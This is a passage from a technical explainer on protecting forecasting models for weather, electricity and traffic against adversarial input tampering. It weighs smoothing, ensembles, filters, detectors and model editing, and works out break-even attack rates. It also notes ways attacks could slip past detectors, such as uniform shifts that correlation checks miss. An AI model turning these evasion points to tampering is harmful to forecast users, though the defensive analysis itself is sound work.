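where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. If the noise is 20 MW and 10% of forecasts show demand above the grid's capacity, an alteration of size 10 MW can move that probability only to between 4% and 22%. This holds for any model. Yoon and colleagues build on this result to limit how far a small alteration can shift the whole forecast distribution.

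The certificate limits how far an alteration can move the forecast, but it doesn't limit the forecast's error. It also weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. A GenCast state has over five million values, and the attack by Imgrund and colleagues changes each by up to 0.25% of its background error. Changes of that size across the whole state have a total ℓ2 size at least 5.6 times one value's background error. With smoothing noise as large as the background error, the certificate would allow a 50% probability to move to almost 0% or 100%. Keeping it between 31% and 69% would require noise about 11 times the background error, which would probably ruin the forecast. Liu and colleagues prove a certificate that covers several related series together, but with ten series it guarantees nothing once the alteration's total size exceeds about a third of σ.

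Smoothing also does not change the average forecast of a linear model, because the noise cancels out and the slopes stay the same. It helps only where the forecast jumps or curves sharply.

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts by drawing 100 possible futures. They added fresh noise to the input before each draw, so smoothing needed no extra forecasts. It usually reduced the error under moderate and large attacks but sometimes raised it slightly under small ones. Training on noisy data helped at every attack size and lowered the average error on clean data, from 0.075 to 0.067 for electricity demand and from 0.131 to 0.127 for road traffic. These two reductions are only about twice their standard error over ten runs. Under large attacks, the best results often came from combining noisy training with smoothing.

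On road traffic, Liu and colleagues' smoothed forecaster had a lower error than their adversarially trained one when there was no attack (0.153 against 0.184). Under the widest attack, the smoothed forecaster's error was more than twice that of the adversarially trained one (0.424 against 0.197). Smoothing also widens the forecast distribution, so an engineer who uses it should recheck calibration.

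### Ensembles of different models

An attacker who faces several models has to find one alteration that misleads most of them. Mahendran and colleagues point out that such an alteration may not exist within the limits of natural noise, and that a wide spread between the models' forecasts would be a sign of trouble.

Unlike adversarial training, averaging the forecasts of several models can weaken their false responses without weakening their response to real weather. Suppose four models share a response to real weather, and each also has equally strong false responses of its own that arose in training. If the false responses are unrelated across models, averaging keeps the shared response in full and roughly halves the false ones. The gain is smaller if the models have learned the same false responses, and most global weather models train on the same reanalysis. They also receive the same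 analysis as input, so a false reading reaches them all.

The main drawback is that each model needs a full training run. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that takes less computation, which makes an ensemble from one trained weather model by multiplying its parameters by random numbers close to 1. The method was tried on four models, including AIFS. At ten days, the ensembles scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower on a CRPS-based skill score than the best model trained to produce an ensemble. The best part of the network to perturb differed from model to model, so each needed its own tuning. Adamov and colleagues did not test the method against attacks. Copies whose parameters differ by a few per cent probably share most of their weaknesses, so separately trained models should protect better.

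### Filtering and denoising inputs

A filter removes unnatural-looking variation from the readings before they reach the model. A median filter, for example, replaces each reading with the middle value of itself and its neighbours. If demand reads 100, 101, 130, 103 and 104 MW, the filter changes 130 to 103, whether the peak was false or real. It does not remove a false rise of 10 MW in every reading, because the middle value rises too.

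Arora (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Common Adversaries*, tried four simple input filters on a small recurrent network: clipping extreme values, median filtering, smoothing over time and rounding inputs to fewer levels. The data were weather readings from Jena, air pollution in Beijing and household appliance energy use. Arora reports that the filters largely restored accuracy after FGSM and multi-step attacks without retraining. The summary of this master's project gives no error figures and mentions no attack designed to pass through the filters. Arora also found that storing the network's parameters with 4 bits each made it more resistant, but this could be false protection, since coarse rounding can hide the gradient from an attacker.

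A learned denoiser can recognise more complicated patterns than a fixed filter. Image researchers often use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the input and then removes it step by step, in the hope of removing the attack too. *TARO* (2026) warns that tests can greatly overstate this protection if the attacker does not compute gradients through the denoiser or ignores its randomness. Running many denoising steps also takes time. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacks against time-series models, notes that defences for such models often trade robustness against accuracy and computation.

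A denoiser for weather data could also mistake a true but unusual reading for noise. If it removed a faint signal of a developing storm, the forecasting model could not recover it.

### Detecting altered inputs

A detector does not affect the forecast unless it raises an alarm, so its main drawback is false alarms. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed one for large time-series models that accept histories of any length.

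1. Split the history into shorter ones, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings.
2. Forecast from each.
3. Measure how closely the forecasts agree.
4. Raise an alarm if the agreement is lower than in nearly all untampered examples.

An attacker designs an alteration for the full history, so it should affect shorter histories differently. Ma and colleagues tested the detector on energy data with three models, including TimesFM and TimeGPT, a commercial model available only through its online service. In the main tests, the detector raised false alarms on 0% to 7% of clean inputs and missed 0% to 9% of attacks. On electricity use data from northern Illinois, a white-box PGD attack raised TimesFM's average error from 0.257 to 0.665, and the detector missed only 1% of the altered inputs.

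The false-alarm rate in that test was 3.9%, or about 28 false alarms a month for an hourly forecast. If attackers altered one input in 10,000, only about one alarm in 400 would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The tests are also weak evidence of how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it. Ma and colleagues argue that such an attacker could not predict how the defender will split the history, but the attack they used to check this altered only 40% of the readings and did not try to make the shorter forecasts agree. They usually measure agreement by correlation, which does not change when a forecast rises by a constant amount, so an attack that raised every forecast evenly could pass unnoticed. However, they report that distance-based measures, which would register uneven rises, work about as well.

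The attack in *INTARG* is harder to detect than a baseline attack because it alters the input only when the model is confident and concentrates on the time steps that matter most.

Attacks look hardest to detect in global weather forecasting, where the GenCast attack escaped a variance test in about 97% of cases or more. Weather centres already check whether observations are plausible and agree with nearby ones, but they designed those checks to catch natural errors. Mahendran and colleagues suggest adding tests for shifts in the data and for physical consistency. They accept that some attacks would still pass, but every check reduces the attacker's choices.

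### A detector and denoiser for wireless traffic

Ilbert and Zhang (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, compared this kind of defence with adversarial training. They forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile base stations in Milan from the readings 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier, training on seven weeks of data and testing on one. In the main tests, a ten-step PGD attack could change one, two or all three readings by up to 30% of the traffic range.

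They built four systems from separately trained networks. The first was an ordinary forecaster, and the second was a forecaster trained only on altered inputs. In the third, a detector sent suspicious inputs through a denoiser and then to the ordinary forecaster. In the fourth, the detector sent suspicious inputs to the forecaster trained on altered inputs and the rest to the ordinary one. The table gives mean squared errors for the first three.

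| System | Clean inputs | One reading altered in 20% of inputs | All readings altered in 50% of inputs | All readings altered in all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecaster | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 0.0662 | 0.1145 |
| Adversarially trained forecaster | 0.0509 | 0.0513 | 0.0544 | 0.0579 |
| Detector, denoiser and ordinary forecaster | 0.0188 | 0.0251 | 0.0507 | 0.0760 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled the clean error, while the detector and denoiser raised it by only 9%. The ordinary forecaster did best under light attack, the denoising system under heavier attack, and the adversarially trained forecaster when the attacker altered everything. The system with two forecasters had a clean error of 0.0234 and an error of 0.0889 under the heaviest attack, both higher than the denoising system's.

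Ilbert and Zhang conclude that a good enough detector and denoiser could remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they used PGD to attack the ordinary forecaster alone. An attacker who also took account of the detector and denoiser could probably do more damage.

The comparison also put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Call volumes had an average standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the budget of 0.3 was larger than the normal variation in the data. Always forecasting the average would give a mean squared error of roughly 0.07, not much worse than the adversarially trained forecaster's 0.0509. Ilbert and Zhang updated the parameters only once per pass through the data, so that forecaster received 15 updates in total and may have needed more training.

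The detector was right on only 61% of clean inputs, so it sent the other 39% to the denoiser unnecessarily. The small rise in clean error suggests that the denoiser did little harm to them. The detector was right on 68% of inputs with one altered reading, so it should be right on about 64% of an even mixture of clean and altered inputs, but the reported figure is 83%.

Ilbert and Zhang also compare their system with an earlier defence, using the figures published for that defence. The earlier defence raised the clean error by 38%, but its starting error was almost four times as large as theirs, so the two percentages are not comparable.

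### Cross-checks and trusted data

A weather centre can compare a learned forecast with a physics-based one. Mahendran and colleagues consider it infeasible to find a harmful alteration for a physics-based model because the search would take too much computing. An alteration designed for a learned model may also have little effect on the physics-based one.

The version that needs the least computation runs the physics-based model only when the learned model predicts an extreme event. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this can expose a false storm but not a hidden one. If an attacker has removed a hurricane from the forecast, the physics-based model doesn't run.

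Running both models every time would close that gap, but it would require the computing that the learned model was meant to save. Centres that still run physics-based forecasts already do that computing. However, a difference between the two forecasts does not show which one is wrong. When the forecasts for Hurricane Isaias differed, the learned model's was right, so always using the physics-based forecast would have meant discarding the better one.

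Using only inputs from trusted sources makes tampering harder in the first place. Imgrund and colleagues suggest this for military and space operations, and accept that it may reduce accuracy. Satellites provide about 90% of the data that weather centres assimilate. US agencies operate 49 of the nearly 100 satellites and European agencies operate 14, so a centre that trusted only those agencies would lose about a third of the satellites. The restriction also fails if someone compromises a trusted source without its owner noticing.

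Protecting the data on its way to the model does not reduce forecast accuracy. Mahendran and colleagues recommend strict access control and encrypted processing of satellite data, and describe how ECMWF divides its network into security zones. These measures stop outsiders, but not a satellite operator that falsifies its own readings.

### Editing a finished model

In *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, Achar (2026) tried to repair TimesFM 2.5 by changing a single table of parameters. Achar divided the input of 1,024 readings into four equal parts and attacked the part with the steepest slopes. Achar then traced which layer of the network turned the altered input into a bad forecast, and edited that layer to restore the clean forecast.

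The edit adds a rank-one matrix to the layer's parameters $W$:

$$W' = W + uv^{\top}.$$

The edit changes the layer's output by $u\,(v\cdot h)$ for features $h$. If $v$ matches the features the attack produces and is nearly orthogonal to those of ordinary inputs, the edit corrects the attacked forecast and leaves other forecasts almost unchanged.

On four electricity series, the edit reduced the mean squared error under PGD by factors of 96 to 860 and had very little effect on other inputs. It also repaired forecasts under two other gradient attacks at several budgets. Achar takes this as a sign that the repair is structural rather than specific to one attack.

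These reductions are far larger than any from adversarial training, but they come from a master's project on four series from one dataset. The summary does not report the most important test, a new attack computed against the edited model. A rank-one edit corrects the layer's response in only one direction, so an attacker could look for another. Editing could be useful as a quick repair once a particular attack is known.

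### Defences that work together

A detector and a more robust model complement each other. If an attacker has to double the size of an alteration to do the same harm, the extra variance that the detector measures quadruples. The detector also lets the engineer train the model on a smaller budget.

Another option is to use the adversarially trained forecaster only on inputs that a detector flags as attacks, and the ordinary forecaster on the rest. With Ilbert and Zhang's clean errors and a false-alarm rate of 4%, the clean error would be about 0.96 × 0.0173 + 0.04 × 0.0509, or 0.0186. That is 8% above the ordinary forecaster's error, compared with 194% above it when the adversarially trained forecaster is used all the time. However, any attack the detector misses goes to the undefended forecaster.

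Using several different models also works well with a physics-based cross-check, because few attacks would mislead them all in the same way and any disagreement between them is a warning. Combining a median filter with randomised smoothing helps less, since neither removes a steady shift in every reading.

Two defences that each work alone may still fail when combined. An engineer should therefore test attacks against the whole system, including any filter, detector and rule for combining forecasts.

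## Deciding whether the protection is worth its cost

Adversarial training usually makes everyday forecasts a little worse and forecasts under attack better. Whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how often attacks happen, which is the figure operators know least about. They can still calculate how common attacks would have to be for the benefit to outweigh the harm, and then judge whether attacks are likely to be that common.

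### The break-even attack rate

Suppose attackers alter a share $p$ of all forecasts. The ordinary model has an average loss of $C_0$ on clean inputs and $A_0$ under attack. The defence raises the clean loss by $c$ and changes the attacked loss to $A_1$. The average losses over all forecasts are

$$\text{ordinary: } (1-p)\,C_0+p\,A_0,\qquad \text{defended: } (1-p)(C_0+c)+p\,A_1.$$

If the defence lowers the attacked loss, the defended model does better overall when

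$$p>\frac{c}{c+A_0-A_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even attack rate. If the defence does not lower the loss under attack, a drop in accuracy is not justified at any attack rate.

In the worked example with one input and a budget of 0.3, adversarial training raises the clean error by 0.021 and lowers the worst-case error by 0.029. It therefore lowers the average error only if more than 0.021/(0.021 + 0.029), or 42%, of forecasts are attacked. At 42%, both models have an average error of about 0.388. Few services could be attacked that often without noticing. If the attacker doesn't know the outcome, the adversarially trained model has a higher error even under attack (0.40 against 0.34), so adversarial training raises the average error at every attack rate.

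Suppose an attack multiplies a model's error by ten, and a defence cuts this to twice the original clean error but makes clean forecasts 5% worse. If the original clean error is 1, the break-even rate is 0.05/(0.05 + 10 − 2), or 0.62%, which is about two daily forecasts a year. At that rate both models have an average error of 1.056.

The same calculation works on measured errors. The table uses Anand and Pappas's road-traffic results and Ilbert and Zhang's wireless-traffic results. Every reading in the attacked inputs was altered.

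| Defence | Clean error added | Attacked error removed | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, road traffic | 0.00068 | 0.00373 | 15% |
| Adversarial training, wireless traffic | 0.0336 | 0.0566 | 37% |
| Detector and denoiser, wireless traffic | 0.0015 | 0.0385 | 4% |

The 37% fits the earlier result that the adversarially trained forecaster beat the ordinary one when half the inputs were attacked.

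An operator who already has a defence that adds less error on clean data should use it as the baseline. Compared with the detector and denoiser, the adversarially trained wireless forecaster increases clean error by 0.0321 and reduces error under attack by only 0.0181. This baseline raises its break-even attack rate from 37% to 64%, although an attacker who took the detector into account would probably lower it.

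Small errors in measuring $c$ can change the decision. In the sensor-fault tests by Windmann and colleagues, PGD training on air-pollution data raised the clean error by 0.004 and reduced the error under the worst fault by 0.038. The training therefore lowers average error if that fault is present more than about 10% of the time. But the 95% interval for the increase in clean error ran from −0.006 to 0.014. At the upper end, the threshold rises to 27%, and at the lower end the training lowers average error even if no fault ever occurs.

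The engineer can choose how strong to make the protection by calculating a break-even rate for each increase in strength. For the five invented versions of a city's demand model in the previous section, moving from the ordinary model to version A is worthwhile if attackers alter more than 1.3% of forecasts. The threshold is 4.3% for moving from A to B, 15% from B to C, and 50% from C to D.

An engineer who knew the attack rate could also set λ, the weight on attacked inputs in training, equal to it. Training would then minimise the average loss over clean and attacked forecasts. In the worked example, with an attack rate of 1%, the model would learn a weight of 0.998 instead of 1, which is practically no defence. Strong adversarial training makes sense at low attack rates only if an attacked forecast does far more harm than its squared error reflects.

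### From errors to decisions

The choice of loss can change the break-even rate several-fold. In the second case, the rate falls from 0.62% to 0.11% if the tenfold and twofold errors are root mean squared errors and the harm grows with the square of the error rather than in proportion to it. Neither choice is necessarily right, because the harm comes from the decisions people base on a forecast.

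Meteorologists often use the cost–loss model to value forecasts. In this model, a user can pay $K$ for protection that prevents a loss $L$ if bad weather comes. If the probability of bad weather is $q$, doing nothing costs $qL$ on average, so the user should pay for protection when $q$ exceeds $K/L$. For example, a port that can avoid \$2 million of storm damage by securing its cranes for \$100,000 should do so whenever the probability of a storm is above 5%.

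The same fault in a forecast can be harmless to one user and expensive for another. At an extreme input in the worked example, the true probability of exceeding a high threshold was 50%, but the adversarially trained model put it at 28%. The port would act on either figure. An airline that had to spend \$800,000 to avoid a \$2 million loss should act only when the probability is above 40%, so with the model's forecast it would wrongly do nothing. That mistake would cost the airline \$200,000 on average. A public weather service has users of both kinds, so no single break-even rate suits them all.

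Suppose that, when no one attacks the forecast, a port prepares for 90% of storms using the ordinary model and 88% using the adversarially trained one, with equally many false alarms. An attacker who tries to hide a storm always succeeds against the ordinary model and succeeds half the time against the adversarially trained one. Each missed storm costs the port \$1.9 million more than a storm it prepared for. On average, adversarial training therefore costs \$38,000 per unattacked storm and saves \$950,000 per attacked storm. It breaks even if attackers try to hide one in 26 storms.

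A forged storm would cost this port \$100,000, one-nineteenth as much as a hidden storm. An engineer training the port's model should therefore focus on defending against attacks that hide storms, unless false alarms become so frequent that staff stop believing the warnings.

These calculations all compare averages. An operator that could be ruined by a single disaster may reasonably give up more for protection than the protection saves on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

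### Attackers who choose their moment

The formula assumes that attacks fall on forecasts at random. If storms hit the port on 1% of days, an attacker who picked days at random would have to tamper with 3.8% of all forecasts, about 14 a year, before the defence was worthwhile. An attacker who could see a storm coming would attack only then, and the defence would be worthwhile at one attack every seven years, or one daily forecast in 2,600. The relevant $p$ is therefore the attack rate among the forecasts that matter most, and the losses in the formula should come from those forecasts too.

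A defence may also put attackers off. If it deters them all, the defended model never suffers an attacked loss, and the condition becomes

$$p_0>\frac{c}{A_0-C_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the attack rate that the ordinary model would have faced. The port's break-even rate falls from 3.8% of storms to 2.2%. In the worked example it falls from 42% to 6.4%, but deterrence isn't plausible there, because the defence reduces the largest possible shift in the forecast only from 0.30 to 0.26.

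Deterrence works only if attackers know about the defence and believe it makes the attack not worth the effort. Some would respond with a larger alteration or move to an undefended service. Publishing the details of the defence would also help an attacker design an alteration that evades it. An operator therefore has little basis for assuming full deterrence. The first formula is the safer guide, with $A_1$ measured under the best attack anyone can find against the defended model.

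### What is known about the attack rate

As of February 2026, Mahendran and colleagues knew of no attack on an AI weather model outside theoretical studies, but they saw possible motives. Climate predictions affect insurance costs and property prices, and weather forecasts move energy and farm commodity markets, so someone who could falsify a forecast might profit by trading on it. They also thought a state might conceivably manipulate its own weather satellites.

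Two months later, someone appears to have tampered with a weather station for money. The temperature sensor at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden jumps on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On the second evening, the reading rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The afternoon's high had been 18.8 °C.

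Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used that sensor to settle bets on the city's daily high temperature. Bets on the two days came to about \$1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that one user won \$14,000 on the first day and another \$20,000 on the second.

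Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint for tampering with an automated data system. It did not connect the readings with the bets, according to Lilley's *Were French weather forecasts manipulated in betting scam?* (2026). Weather enthusiasts suggested that a hairdryer or a lighter had been used. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. In July ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, which it regards as illegal gambling. Polymarket was contesting the block in August, and the manipulation was still only an allegation, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

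If the allegation is true, the case shows that people will falsify weather data for quite modest sums. But it was not an attack on a learned model. The bets depended on the recorded temperature, so the culprit did not need to change a forecast or know how a model works. The alteration was also neither small nor well hidden. In The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company monitors the station for insurance contracts, described it as an isolated jump at one station. Adversarial training against faint changes spread across a weather map would not have prevented it.

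A court case in Colorado gives firmer evidence of motive. Two farmers pleaded guilty to a scheme to make rainfall look lower, because their federally subsidised insurance paid out in dry periods. Between July 2016 and June 2017, the conspirators covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone and cut their wires. Some of the gauges belonged to the US government's weather agency. The two men agreed to pay over \$6.5 million and received prison sentences of two and six months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Again, the culprits falsified the record that decided a payment and did not need to change a forecast.

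Both cases suggest that tampering can go unnoticed. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that a farmhand who took part in the Colorado tampering told the government it went back ten years, much longer than the period in the criminal case. The farmhand wanted a share of any settlement, however, and so had a reason to exaggerate. In Paris, private observers reported the odd readings to Météo-France.

A subtle attack on a forecast would be harder to spot. The variance test that Imgrund and colleagues tried on the GenCast attack caught about 3% of the alterations to wind and temperature forecasts. At that rate, it would have a 54% chance of missing all of the first 20 attacks. The lack of known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Better evidence is that an attack would take a lot of skill and access to the data, while a dishonest bettor or farmer can get the same money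 with a heat source or wire.

Attacks on forecasting models could become more likely. Mahendran and colleagues describe an ECMWF project that tries to forecast directly from observations, without first blending them into an analysis. Without that step, an attacker who controlled some instruments would face one less obstacle to getting false readings into the model. Betting on temperatures could also create a new motive. Someone who forged a heat wave in a widely used forecast could bet against it at good odds, and would win when the heat wave didn't arrive.

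### Warnings, power grids and trading

The break-even calculation can show which unknown figure matters most. Every input in the table is a guess, chosen to be simple and not absurd.

| Use | Everyday cost of the defence | Harm it prevents per attack | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| National storm warnings | 10 lives a year | 250 lives | one attack in 25 years |
| City electricity demand | \$6 an hour | about \$50,000 | about one hour a year |
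| Share trading | \$10 a trade | \$800 | about one trade in 80 |

For storm warnings, we guess that forecasts save 1,000 lives a year, that the defence makes them 1% less effective, and that a storm hidden by an attack would kill 500 people, half of whom the defence would save. Nobody has measured the loss of effectiveness for a global weather model. If it were 0.1%, one attack every 250 years would be enough to justify the defence, but if it were 10%, there would have to be one every two and a half years. An estimate of the attack rate is of little use while the loss is this uncertain, so the first step is to train a global weather model with the defence and measure its accuracy on severe storms.

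The result also depends on human forecasters. If specialists comparing several models would catch nine out of ten hidden storms anyway, the defence would save only 25 lives per attack, and the break-even rate would rise to one attack every two and a half years. The specialists might also make up for some of the lost accuracy, but probably a smaller share, since a 1% decline is hard to notice in any one forecast. The case for adversarial training is therefore weakest at a weather centre whose staff already compare the learned model with a physics-based one, and stronger for a service that issues automatic warnings from a single model.

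Compared with the ordinary electricity demand model, version B adds 0.6 MW to the clean error and cuts the attacked error from 60 MW to 36 MW. If each megawatt of error costs \$10 an hour in short-notice purchases, the defence costs \$6 in an ordinary hour and saves \$240 in an attacked one. It therefore breaks even when 2.4% of hours are attacked, which is over 200 hours a year.

But suppose the city has only 50 MW in reserve, and each megawatt of demand it can't meet costs \$5,000 an hour. An attack that makes the forecast 60 MW too low leaves the city 10 MW short, which costs \$50,000 an hour, whereas an error of 36 MW stays within the reserve. The break-even rate falls to about one hour a year. Whether the attack can exhaust the reserve matters far more than the average error. Buying another 10 MW of reserve would prevent the same shortage without making the forecast less accurate, so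 the operator should compare its price with that of the protection.

In trading, a small loss of accuracy can be very expensive. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a share price correctly 52% of the time, and each trade wins or loses \$1,000. The average profit is \$40 a trade. If the defence lowers the success rate to 51.5%, the average profit falls by a quarter, to \$30. Suppose also that, under attack, the ordinary model is always wrong and the defended one is right 40% of the time. The ordinary model then loses \$1,000 on each attacked trade, and the defended one loses \$200 on average. With these figures, the defence pays if attackers target more than about 1.2% of trades.

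That rate may be less far-fetched in a market than elsewhere, because rivals can change the prices a model reads by placing their own orders, without breaking into any system. However, a trading firm also notices losses quickly. It can stop trading after a run of them, whereas a weather service has to keep issuing forecasts through the hurricane season. The firm can also limit the size of each trade, and both measures cap the harm without changing the model.

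### Legal requirements and standards

The EU's AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15(5), these systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples and attacks on the training data. The article does not prescribe adversarial training, so a provider could choose a detector or another measure that suits the risk. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider who gave up too much accuracy for robustness could breach it.

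Mahendran and colleagues say that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. The three have technical backgrounds and their view has no legal force. It also leaves open how the Act applies to a private company that sells forecasts. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of electricity. A demand forecast that directly controls a grid's safety systems might therefore count as high-risk, while one that only guides a trader's purchases probably would not.

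Mahendran and colleagues recommend voluntary codes of conduct on cybersecurity and human oversight for weather services that the Act does not cover. The Act encourages such codes for systems that are not high-risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, most recently in 2025, as non-binding guidance. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. Engineers can use it as a checklist when choosing which tampering to defend against. Mahendran and colleagues report that, according to the taxonomy, adversarial training can improve security but reduce performance, and this trade-off is an open and possibly unsolvable problem. The taxonomy also describes a shortage of benchmarks for such attacks, so operators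 have to rely on red-teaming and penetration tests. Neither the Act nor the taxonomy sets an attack rate above which an operator must defend a model, or a limit on how much the defence may reduce accuracy.
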